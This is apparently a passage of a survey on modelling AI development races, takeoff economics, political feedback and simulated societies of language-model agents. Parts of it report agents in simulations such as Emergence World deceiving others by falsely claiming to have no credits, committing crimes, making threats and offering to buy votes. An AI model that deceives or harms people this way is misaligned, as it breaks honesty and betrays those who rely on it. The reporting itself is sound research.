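A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately: two safe players got 1 unit each, two unsafe players got 2 each, and in a mixed round the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead then won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked losing everything. That risk was the proportion of the player's moves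 that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each before accounting for the risk. The risk reduced that to 61 in the 10 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Even so, people chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate test of people's willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results did not match their model.

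*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with a model that has a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong imitation of success, the model predicts unsafe play of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent in the three groups. The participants showed no such collapse. The model predicts it because a conditionally safe player who meets an unsafe one stays half a step behind and never faces the risk of a setback, so when that risk is 90 per cent, losing is better than winning. With real AI systems, a catastrophe might also harm the developer in second place.

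Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data much more closely by cutting β from 2 to 0.01 and having players switch strategy at random more often. The closer fit is only weak support for the model, because players who picked among the four strategies at random would already be unsafe half the time.

The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. The odds of someone choosing the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so. People who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play only after rounds in which both players had been safe, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. In a simpler version, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe.

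A modeller can therefore be more confident about including retaliation than about including fear of falling behind. Even the evidence for retaliation, though, comes from people who were playing for a few pounds and whose setbacks hurt nobody else. Pham and colleagues also found that people's rates of unsafe play covered almost the whole possible range, while each language model they tested kept to its own narrower range. Average rates for seven models ran from 17 to 83 per cent in the first five rounds.

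### Whether to start at all

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the earlier decision of whether to start self-improvement when a rival faces the same choice. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and expected damage of r to both sides. If neither starts, both get 0.

Suppose first that the damage from two processes adds up. Starting then changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. Conitzer works through three values of r:

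- At 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2.
- At 3/4, both still start, but each loses 1/2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.
- At 3/2, neither starts, because the damage to oneself outweighs the benefit.

The dilemma therefore exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

However, self-improvement may either always end in disaster or never do so, with nobody knowing which. A second process would then add no risk. With r at 3/2, a player whose rival has started loses 3/2 by holding back but only 1/2 by joining in. If the rival holds back, the player does better by holding back too. It is therefore stable for both to start or for neither to start, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one is lighting candles anyway, the other may as well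 light some too.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes, and what an agreement has to do depends on which is closer. In the Stag Hunt, each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will, so an agreement has to provide that confidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side would hold back even then, so an agreement also needs penalties. The race model changes in a similar way within its middle region. When the risk is above 67 per cent, safety is the better reply to a safe rival, but unsafe conduct still spreads more easily until the risk reaches 78 per cent.

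The loser's payoff can matter just as much. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the country that comes second cannot control the outcome, so racing is the only rational strategy even if the winner will probably not survive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets a loser keep part of the payoff if the race ends safely, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for focusing on winner-takes-all contests and neglecting the social context.

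### When being ahead makes a developer faster

Neither the race model nor the experiment includes self-improving AI. An unsafe developer moves at 1.5 times the safe speed no matter how much progress it has made.

Even if a developer's speed depended on its own capability, an unsafe year would give it the same lead whether it came early or late, as long as cutting corners multiplied the growth rate by the same factor at every level of capability. With a factor of 1.5, the developer would gain half a year on a safe rival. The rival could cancel that lead with an unsafe year of its own at any time before the finish. Until then, the lead would stay at half a year, though the ratio of their capabilities might become enormous.

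The race changes more if speed depends on the lead, for instance because chips and customers go to whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader in the experiment's race gets an extra 0.2 steps per round for every step of its lead, and one player makes an unsafe move in the first round. If both players are safe after that, the lead starts at half a step and grows by 20 per cent a round. If the follower instead replies with an unsafe move straight away, it is still 0.1 steps behind. If it waits nine rounds, the lead is 2.6 steps and the leader's bonus is larger than the half step that an unsafe move gains. The follower can then never catch up, even if the leader is always safe.

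Such a bonus makes it more valuable to cut corners first and less valuable to do so from far behind, so unsafe conduct would probably be concentrated at the start. It also widens the middle region of the race model. Suppose an unsafe developer with a growing lead finishes three times as fast as a safe one, instead of 1.5 times. Two unsafe developers stay level and get no bonus, so the first threshold remains 33 per cent. The second rises from 78 per cent to 87 per cent, or 1 − 1/(2 × 3 + 1.5).

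Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines a choice of speed with a takeoff. Over the 18-month takeoff, research using the same computing power becomes ten times as fast, and the second half of the rise in capability takes only about 3 months. Each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to use for research. Using more raises its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three laboratories' stakes. Each laboratory counts only a third of the risk it adds.

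When laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6 per cent. The racing figures are inputs. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted how much a head start improves the odds of winning so that the model matched them. Halving that advantage lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the probability to 49 per cent. The benefit of the common rule also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates over time, without which laboratories would not slow down even under the rule.

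The laboratories in Gan's model choose their research share once and keep it, so they cannot slow down when they are ahead or respond when a rival speeds up. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to slow down together when capabilities are hidden. To study these decisions during a takeoff, a simulation would need to let developers revise their choices at every step, knowing their own capability but only estimating their rivals'. It would also need to delay the effect of each choice by the generation time, so that a developer that falls behind cannot respond at once.

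## Adding an economy and a political response

The race models simulate only the competing laboratories. To study how a takeoff affects society, a modeller has to add people who earn wages, pay taxes and vote, and then decide how AI and society affect each other. AI affects society through jobs, profits and ownership, while money, demand and laws affect how fast developers can improve AI. Most models include AI's effects on society, but many leave out society's effects on AI, so their simulated society cannot influence how AI develops.

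### An economy of 2,000 households

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, built an agent-based model to find out which taxes can reach the profits from AI. The agents are 2,000 households, and the economy also includes a single firm representing all business, a state, and foreign owners who may hold part of the country's capital or the AI itself. Each run lasts 600 periods, and the interest and depreciation rates suggest that a period is roughly a year.

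The model represents AI through an automation index, the share of tasks that machines do instead of workers. The index starts at 0.50 and climbs to about 0.95 along an S-shaped curve. As it climbs, a larger share of the country's income goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A more detailed version has separate curves for robots, which take over routine work, and AI, which takes over cognitive work later, faster and to a greater extent.

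Households earn unequal returns on their wealth, and the differences persist. A household that earns 5 percentage points more than average this year can expect to earn about 2 points more than average in ten years. By then it will have about 40 per cent more wealth than a household that started with the same amount and earned average returns, even if neither saves anything from its wages. Each period about 2 per cent of households die and poorer ones replace them, which stops wealth from concentrating without limit.

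The model is also stock-flow consistent, which means that every payment must be received by someone. If the firm pays 100 in wages, households receive 100. Deposits across the four sectors must add up to zero, because one sector's deposit is another's debt, and everyone's net worth must add up to the value of the capital stock. This is useful in a simulation of AI because the modeller has to decide who pays the AI's owner and what the owner does with the money.

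Balanced books do not make every result believable. Two of the simulated states promised everyone a basic income but levied an income tax of only 15 per cent. They ended with debts of about 420 times annual output per head, which no real lender would have financed.

### Two taxes and two kinds of owner

Wossnig measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households have the same wealth and 1 if one household has everything. Without a government, the coefficient ends at about 0.63. A wealth tax of 2 per cent a year brings it down to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it at 0.58.

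The households start at about 0.6, so the final 0.63 does not measure AI's effect on inequality. It depends mainly on how unequal the returns are. The coefficient ends at 0.44 if the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points instead of 5, and at 0.75 if it is 7. The wealth tax also succeeds partly because of the model's assumptions. The state takes shares from the rich at book value, and prices do not fall however many it takes. Wossnig therefore treats the size of the reduction as an upper bound.

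More of the paper concerns who owns the AI. An AI company can charge more than its service costs to provide, and Wossnig sets this extra profit, the rent, at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13 per cent of national output. If the company is foreign, the rent leaves the country as a licence fee, and the owner uses it to buy up domestic capital. The table shows the long-run results for such a country.

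| Policy | Tax revenue from capital and AI, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on departing licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect but misses most of the surplus, because competition has pushed down the return on machines anyone can build. Corporation tax also misses the rent, because the local firm deducts the licence fee as a cost. A wealth tax on residents does not apply to an owner who lives abroad.

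If residents own the AI, the rent stays in the country and the problem becomes domestic inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership, and a 5 per cent wealth tax brings it back to about 0.54. A country therefore needs a levy at the border if it imports its AI, but can use ordinary wealth taxes if its residents own it.

The foreign share of 69 per cent depends heavily on one simplification in the basic version, which has no trade in goods, so the foreign owner can spend its income only on the country's assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take the whole rent home as goods, its share of the capital falls to zero, and output falls to about 70 per cent of the earlier level because less money goes into domestic investment. The ranking of the taxes is more robust and stayed the same when the size of the rent changed. But if competition between AI models drives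 the rent to zero, the foreign takeover stops and the levy raises no revenue.

### Automation on a fixed schedule

Wossnig sets the automation curve in advance, so no tax, shortage of money or change of government can speed it up or delay it. In one optional version, the owner responds to a tax by deploying less AI, and output falls by about a fifth, but machines still become able to do more of the work on the same schedule.

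The schedule is also slow. At the speed Wossnig chose for AI, a standard S-shaped curve takes about 44 periods to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise. If a period is a year, the households have four decades to adjust, while the takeoff in Gan's race model lasted 18 months. To use this economy for a takeoff, a modeller would need to make the period much shorter and convert every annual rate in the program to match.

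An imposed schedule is a reasonable choice for studying who gains from automation once it happens, which is the paper's subject. However, it cannot show whether a tax would delay a takeoff, because the modeller has fixed the timing in advance.

### GATE, where output pays for more AI

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, calculates automation within the model instead of taking it as an input. Epoch AI describes its core as a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, developers use that power to train and run more capable AI, and the AI takes over human tasks. This raises output, allowing more investment.

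The model consists of a few aggregate stocks, like a system-dynamics model, but an imaginary planner sets the flows between them instead of a fixed rule. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital. By default, it foresees the whole future and chooses the path with the most valuable consumption over time. Chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, and expanding the supply quickly costs disproportionately more, so the planner cannot buy all the chips it wants at once.

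Automation depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The user chooses how much effective compute AI needs to do every human task and how far below that level automation begins to rise. Suppose full automation takes a training run of 10^36 calculations and the rise begins at 10^31. Each tenfold increase between those points automates another fifth of the tasks not yet automated at 10^31.

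The last few tasks matter far more than the first. In *GATE*, tasks complement one another, so plentiful AI labour in some of them leaves the economy waiting for the rest. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for every automated task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, meaning that they replace one another poorly. The economy's total labour input, relative to its level before automation, is then:

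| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Displaced workers leave the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Output rises less than this because production also needs capital and land. *GATE* offers only these two extreme assumptions about displaced workers and does not model intermediate cases, such as workers who spend two years retraining.

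### Twenty-five trillion dollars

The loop produces very high growth and investment. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027 in the default scenario. Epoch AI reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the model was $25 trillion. This is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate, their data-centre project, and about half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. The planner spends this much because full automation would eventually replace most of that labour. After working with the model, Epoch AI came to think that explosive growth was possible in more scenarios than it had expected.

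The $25 trillion is what a planner with perfect foresight would spend, not a forecast of what companies will do. Actual spending could be lower because the world invests too little in AI or because investors know of obstacles that the equations omit, and the runs don't show which explanation is right. Two optional settings narrow the gap. One makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it is complete, and the other makes research look less rewarding than it is, as it does to a company whose rivals can copy its results.

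*GATE* contains no wages, prices or interest rates, and no companies that compete or hold back a system for strategic reasons. It assumes that data never run short, which could make automation arrive too early in the model. It also assumes that AI has no effect on research outside hardware and software, which could make growth too slow. The model becomes unreliable near full automation because the planner trains larger systems only to automate more human tasks, and so stops training once none remain.

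How a model treats AI research matters most for studying self-improvement. When Ord put AI labour into Jones's equation, more efficient AI directly increased the number of researchers. In *GATE*, hardware and software progress depends on how much money the planner spends on research, so better AI speeds up research only by making the whole economy richer. The model therefore can't represent a laboratory whose AI rewrites its own training methods in a few months, before the rest of the economy is affected.

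Only the user can set policies, by capping the size of training runs, taxing hardware or changing the returns to research before starting the program. The model contains no government that could respond as automation proceeds.

### When lost wages become lost sales

AI cannot cause a recession in either economy. Wossnig assumes that the country always produces everything it can. A later version adds unemployment, but this only divides the same wage bill among fewer people and does not affect production. The planner in *GATE* has no unsold goods.

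Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, allows for that possibility in an aggregate model. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms lose sales. To protect their profits, those firms replace workers too. New kinds of work pull in the other direction. In words, the central equation is:

change in labour's share of income = new tasks for people − direct replacement by AI − extra replacement caused by weak demand

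The spiral is weaker if owners of capital spend more of their income. Chen assumes that people spend 85 per cent of income from work and 15 per cent of income from capital. If labour's share falls from 56 to 46 per cent, consumption then drops from 54 to 47 per cent of output. The evidence Chen cites suggests that owners spend 30 to 40 per cent of income from capital. At 35 per cent, the same fall in labour's share would lower consumption from 63 to 58 per cent of output, a loss of five points instead of seven. Chen uses 15 per cent because the formula requires the two spending rates to add up to 100 per cent, and considers the stronger spiral suitable for a stress test.

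AI capability grows at an assumed rate of 5, 20 or 40 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, new tasks roughly make up for the lost ones. At 20 per cent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years if the government does nothing. It fell by 5 per cent in the American recession of 2007 to 2009. At 40 per cent, consumption falls by 15 to 30 per cent.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. The median run was benign, but about 14 per cent of runs had a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. That share would be the probability of a crisis only if the ranges Chen drew from matched the real odds, which nobody knows.

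A large, early government transfer to households changes the outcome considerably. With AI growing at 20 per cent a year, a transfer rate of 10 per cent that begins within six months keeps labour's share above 40 per cent. The crisis deepens roughly in proportion to the delay. Here too, the modeller chooses the date and amount of the transfer, and the model does not simulate how a government would be persuaded to make it.

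A modeller building on the paper has two problems to fix. Falling prices could protect what people can buy even if their wages stagnate. Chen discusses this effect but assumes in the simulations that the loss of wages outweighs it. The calculation of when the spiral becomes explosive also contains a sign error. Weak demand is supposed to push labour's share further down, but in the published derivation it pulls the share back towards its resting point. A modeller would need to derive the threshold again before using it.

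### Reality, perception and response

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system-dynamics model in which politics can push back. It has three layers:

- **Reality** contains the technology and the market for it.
- **Perception** contains the harm that AI does now and the harm that people expect from it.
- **Response** contains public concern, activism, lobbying, and national and international regulation.

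Each layer feeds the next, and an arrow from the last returns to the first, so regulation can restrain AI development.

Four feedback loops run through these layers. More capable AI attracts investment and improves research tools, both of which increase capability further. Safety researchers can use more capable AI to improve control over it, but they compete with capability research. Harm and loss of control increase public anger, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up this response, and companies with money at stake obstruct it.

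Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means AI with full human-level generality, which is about where takeoff starts. The team warns that many of the model's assumptions fail at that point, so the model is about politics in the years before takeoff, when governments may or may not prepare for it.

The model also replaces scandals and accidents with a smooth rate of incidents, which affects when governments act. Suppose public anger fades by half each year, and parliament acts when anger exceeds 5 points. A steady inflow of 2 points a year never raises anger above 2.9, so parliament never acts. One scandal worth 8 points every four years adds the same amount on average but triggers a law at once. A modeller who expects governments to respond to headlines should simulate separate events at random dates.

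The team's main conclusion is that some of the signal is lost at each step on the long path from an advance in AI to a law. People have to notice the harm, care about it, put pressure on politicians and get past the lobbyists. If each of five steps passes on 80 per cent of the signal, only about a third arrives. If the public overreacts at one step and doubles the signal instead, 82 per cent arrives. The team therefore values anything that removes a delay, such as rules that force companies to report incidents, or that amplifies the response.

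These results reflect what the team already believed. The team had no record of similar events to check the model against, so when a run looked implausible, it reconsidered the logic. The resulting runs are therefore not independent evidence about what governments will do.

### A race between capacity and its limiter

The team's most useful result comes from a much smaller model, in which a self-reinforcing capacity grows and a limiter tries to catch up. The limiter could be regulation or the ability to control AI. The team describes the result in words, and the equations below are a reconstruction that reproduces it:

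gap = capacity − limiter

growth of capacity = a × gap

growth of limiter = c × gap

growth of gap = (a − c) × gap

Only the unrestrained part of capacity feeds further growth, and the same part provokes the response. If c is greater than a, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If c is smaller, the gap grows exponentially. Take a = 0.5 a year, a capacity of 1 and a limiter that starts at zero:

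| Strength of response c | Capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11 | rises in a straight line |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 23 | 296 | rises exponentially |

In the last row, regulation gets stronger every year but still falls further behind, so a government that judged its progress by counting new laws would wrongly think it was catching up.

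In this version, delaying the response makes the outcome worse, but capacity still levels off, because the team's result depends only on the ratio of c to a. If a response of strength 1 begins after two years, capacity levels off at 5.4 instead of 2. If it begins after four years, capacity levels off at about 15.

A late response can fail permanently if improvement speeds up as capability rises. Suppose capacity grows at 0.5 × gap^1.5, which is the earlier growth rule with a returns exponent of 1.5, while the response stays at 1 × gap. The response can now contain growth only if the gap is below 4 when it starts. Without any restraint, capacity goes from 1 to 4 in two years. A response that begins immediately holds capacity to about 1.5, and one that begins after a year holds it to about 3.5. One that begins after two years and a day never catches up, and capacity reaches infinity at a finite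 date. A modeller who assumes simple exponential growth would miss this threshold and conclude that a delay raises capacity but never makes the response fail.

### Which way the arrows point

The four models differ most in whether anything in society can reach back and change the AI.

| Model | What drives AI's progress | What society can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wossnig | an imposed schedule | a tax can reduce how much AI the owner deploys, but not what AI can do |
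| *GATE* | investment, which output pays for | a richer economy speeds it up; the user can add caps and taxes in advance |
| Chen | an imposed growth rate | weak demand makes firms adopt AI faster, but capability does not respond |
| AI Safety Camp model | growth that feeds on itself and attracts investment | public anger leads to regulation, which slows it; lobbying weakens the regulation |

In the first and third, the effects run mostly from AI to society. In the other two, society can also change the pace of AI progress, through money in one and politics in the other. None of the four combines households, a government that reacts during the simulation, and AI that improves itself beyond human level.

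Combining the parts could reverse some of the results. In Chen's model, weak demand speeds up automation because struggling firms want to cut wages. If AI progress also depended on investment, as it does in *GATE*, the same recession would leave less money for chips and research, which might slow AI down. Which effect is larger would depend on whether AI developers are funded by sales or by investors who expect a takeoff. Unemployment would also make people angry, and in the AI Safety Camp model anger leads to regulation. Lower investment and new regulation could therefore stop a crisis that reinforces itself in Chen's model.

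The modeller can test how much society's effect on AI matters by running the combined program twice with the same random draws. In the first run, the full model determines AI's path. In the second, the modeller replays a path recorded from a run without regulation, so society cannot affect it. If the two runs produce similar results, an imposed path was good enough for the question being studied. If the results differ, any conclusion about policy drawn from an imposed path depends on the assumption that the policy could not slow the AI.

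## Choosing the inhabitants: hand-written rules or language models

Every household, laboratory and government in the models so far follows rules that a modeller wrote by hand. A modeller can instead describe the situation in words and let a large language model decide what an inhabitant does. These language-model agents can do things nobody programmed, such as write a manifesto or beg for money they don't need. But the modeller can no longer trace a decision to a line of code.

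### What hand-written rules can produce

When a rule-based model gives a strange result, the modeller can switch off one rule at a time and rerun the program until the result disappears. The modeller can also derive some results, such as the thresholds in the race between safe and unsafe developers, with a few lines of algebra and without running the program. But a developer in that race has only two moves, so it will never propose a merger, leak a rival's plans or lobby for a law. A rule-based society can still produce overall patterns that surprise its author, such as the unequal wealth in Sugarscape, but its individual members can only take the actions the author gave them.

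*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) uses such a model to study whether AI will crowd out human judgment. Its NetLogo agents are of four types: cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", who amplify cooperation. Monasterio Astobiza varied the resources, crowding, stress and network, and tracked 12 measures. The paper reports 157,097 iterations. His own account, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, instead gives 157,000 as the number of agents, but the paper is the more reliable source.

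Cooperation lasted only when the resource setting was at least 6. Sparse populations reached a strong consensus, while crowded ones broke into competing groups. Alignment, which here means how far the agents' behaviour converged, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in every condition. The conclusion was that human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at aligning and optimising.

The model can't support that conclusion. All four types are artificial agents, so the simulation contains no humans who could lose their agency. Alignment also stays within a band 0.09 wide, so it doesn't rise towards uniformity. The author draws the link to human agency afterwards, by analogy, with AI-assisted hiring as the main example. The paper itself is more careful, and warns against seeing intelligence in agents that only follow rules.

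The resource threshold is a more interesting result, but a threshold like this can come from the settings. If each agent uses four units of food per step and helping others uses two more, cooperators survive only if they get at least six. This would look like a discovery in the output, although six is the sum of two numbers in the code. With hand-written rules, anyone can check for this by changing those amounts and seeing whether the threshold changes with them.

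### How a language-model agent takes a turn

*TerraLingua* (2026) puts 20 language-model agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, which wraps round at the edges like Sugarscape's. At each step, the program does four things:

1. It writes a prompt for each agent with the rules of the world, what the agent can see nearby, its energy and remaining lifetime, its personality traits, any messages from neighbours and the actions it can take.
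2. It adds a short note that the agent wrote to itself at the previous step.
3. It sends the prompt to the language model, which replies with one action, a new note and, if it likes, a message to the neighbours.
4. Once all the replies are in, it carries out the actions in random order.

The language model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent has learned must be in its next prompt. In *TerraLingua*, an agent's note can hold at most 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

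The agents eat, give or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written objects, called artifacts, which others can read and edit. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. The team ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps, and used the same mid-sized DeepSeek model for every run.

| Condition | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
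| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

In *TerraLingua*, agents prompted to be creative wrote almost twice as many artifacts but neglected to gather food and reproduce, and their colonies barely outlasted a single lifetime. Colonies also died out sooner when agents had a longer memory, which the paper attributes to the extra mental load. Few modellers would have written a rule that produced this effect. But it may come from one model's weakness with long prompts, in which case it has little to do with societies.

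The two kinds of inhabitant responded to abundance in opposite ways. In Monasterio Astobiza's model, cooperation needed abundant resources. In *TerraLingua*, aggression was rare in every condition, but agents with plentiful food were more aggressive than agents in any other condition except the one where nobody could read artifacts. Neither result settles how real AI systems would behave when resources are abundant.

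### One sentence in the prompt

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself expensive. Their five agents run on small open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, and each agent pays energy for every token it generates:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model of size 4 uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one of size 9 uses 45. Agents gain energy by answering exam questions, which give 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Each day they recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. An agent with no energy stops until another agent donates some.

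Hansen and colleagues ran the society for 30 days, five times with each of two goals. When agents were prompted to maximise their own energy, none donated. The three small models stayed active for all 30 days, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 days on average. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one small agent used 29 per cent of its actions to donate and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Nearly all donations went to the two larger models, which then stayed active for 19 and 10 days. These two earned back less than half of the energy they used, so the agents were supporting the members least able to replace their own energy.

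A modeller who wrote the rules by hand would have had to decide in advance whether agents rescue one another. Here, changing one sentence produced the behaviour. Removing the extra charge for size also removed the rescues, because no agent ran out of energy. In another variant, agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did so, four times, under the selfish goal.

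### Five towns and four models

The best-known of these simulations is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), by the start-up Emergence AI. It ran five towns for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, over 40 locations and more than 120 tools, which were actions such as voting, writing a blog or setting fire to a building. Many tools worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to be in the library to do research. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They could also pass laws with 70 per cent approval.

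The towns had the same ten characters and the same rules, and differed only in the language model behind the agents. The crime counts for the four single-model towns come from the *Fortune* report *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026).

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
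| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, ended after 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 237, including threats | 15 |

The differences between the towns are too large to dismiss, and Akkil and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they repeated the runs. But they published figures from only one run per town and used cheaper models instead of each company's best, so the table isn't a ranking of companies.

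The prompts also strongly influenced how much crime occurred and what the laws were about. Every agent has an "influence" score to keep up, and its prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. Anchor is a "conflict mediator" whose role description recommends "physical confrontations". In the Grok town, the first fight that the paper describes was between Anchor and Blackbox, an intelligence specialist with instructions to "take what you can". In the Claude town, the agents passed a tax on inaction on the first day. Flora proposed it, and her role description calls for taxes and "an economy where doing nothing is expensive". Still, the models responded differently to the same instructions, which is a real finding.

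The town of Claude agents had no crime, but agents there asked others for credits, claiming to have none left while still holding some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases against the town's accounts, more than in any other town. The Grok town had only four, but it lasted four days, so the daily rates are about the same. If one agent tells the same lie to five others, that counts as five cases.

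The researchers had to check the accounts because the language model that first searched them for lies was unreliable. In the mixed town it flagged 28 actions as deceptive, and the records confirmed 12 of them. It had mistaken some accurate complaints about theft and arson for lies. What agents said was also a poor guide to what they did. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two deals went through across all five towns, and in one of those the recipient later refunded the payment.

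Akkil and colleagues' main conclusion is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, so testing a model by itself is not enough. They base this on the mixed town, where Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own town. Claude agents' violations rose from none to three. One agent committed all three when it threatened and robbed Flora, who had twice burned down its home. This retaliation is a clear example of neighbours affecting behaviour, but the Grok figures are weaker evidence. Grok played three of the ten characters in the mixed town, and neither Anchor nor Flora was among them, so some of the fall could come from having quieter roles.

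### An AI race without AI progress

A prototype from a research incubator comes closer to the subject of takeoff, simulating four AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek) under the governments of the United States and China. Each company's own language model plays it. Each turn covers a year, and a company can take up to two of seven actions, which include buying computing power, investing, lobbying its government and damaging a rival's influence. A panel of three language models checks each move, and panels also score the results and update the values of the two governments.

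The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, for three simulated years each. Runs in which the companies sent one another messages scored higher on general prosperity. Changing the weights in the scoring formula changed the companies' strategies, and they pursued resources when resources counted for more. Both results depend on the judges, and Claude, GPT and Gemini are judges as well as players.

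For anyone studying self-improvement, the prototype's larger gap is that companies have no capability score and no research action. They hold computing power, capital and influence, but they can't turn computing power into better AI. The race can therefore produce rivalry and lobbying but no takeoff.

### What the agents could change about themselves

A language-model agent consists of a model, the text in its prompt and the tools it can use. The four simulations differ in which of these parts agents can change.

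| Simulation | Memory and instructions | Tools | New agents | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergence World* | agents write memories, diaries and core beliefs | new ones after a vote and a code review | possible by vote, but none appeared | fixed |
| *TerraLingua* | agents rewrite a short note | fixed, but agents can write artifacts | agents reproduce; the program mutates the traits | fixed |
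| *The Energy Society* | the program records the last ten rounds | fixed | none | fixed |
| Company race | companies' values can shift by up to 5 points a turn | fixed | none | fixed |

None of these agents redesigns itself in the sense that matters for a takeoff. Most of what they do is learning.

*Emergence World* comes closest to simulating self-improving AI. Its agents can add beliefs to a section of their prompt called the "soul", which takes priority over the rest. Its constitution also allows them to "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves", but they have no way to change the language model they run on. Agents can write code for new tools, and across all five towns they got two approved and used them nine times in total. Neither tool made agents better at writing tools. The mixed town also voted to create an eleventh resident and prepared a welcome letter, but the new agent never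 appeared.

Agents in *TerraLingua* have offspring, but they don't design better successors. The parent chooses a name and an amount of energy. The program then copies the parent's personality and changes some of the traits at random, which is closer to biological evolution than to engineering.

Agents could redesign themselves if they were allowed to rewrite the code around their model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A simpler option would be to let agents in *The Energy Society* buy a bigger model with the energy they earn, so that greater ability could bring more income and further upgrades. Under the current energy charges, the buyer would probably soon run out of energy, because the bigger models used more than they earned. A modeller would have to choose charges that let bigger models earn more than they use, and that choice could determine whether a takeoff happens.

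### Copies of one mind

Agents that run on the same model are less independent of each other than people are, so a simulation with a thousand copies of one model may be closer to asking one person a thousand times than to polling a thousand people. In the Claude town, 98 per cent of votes across 58 proposals were in favour. In the AI race experiment, each language model's play varied less than people's did.

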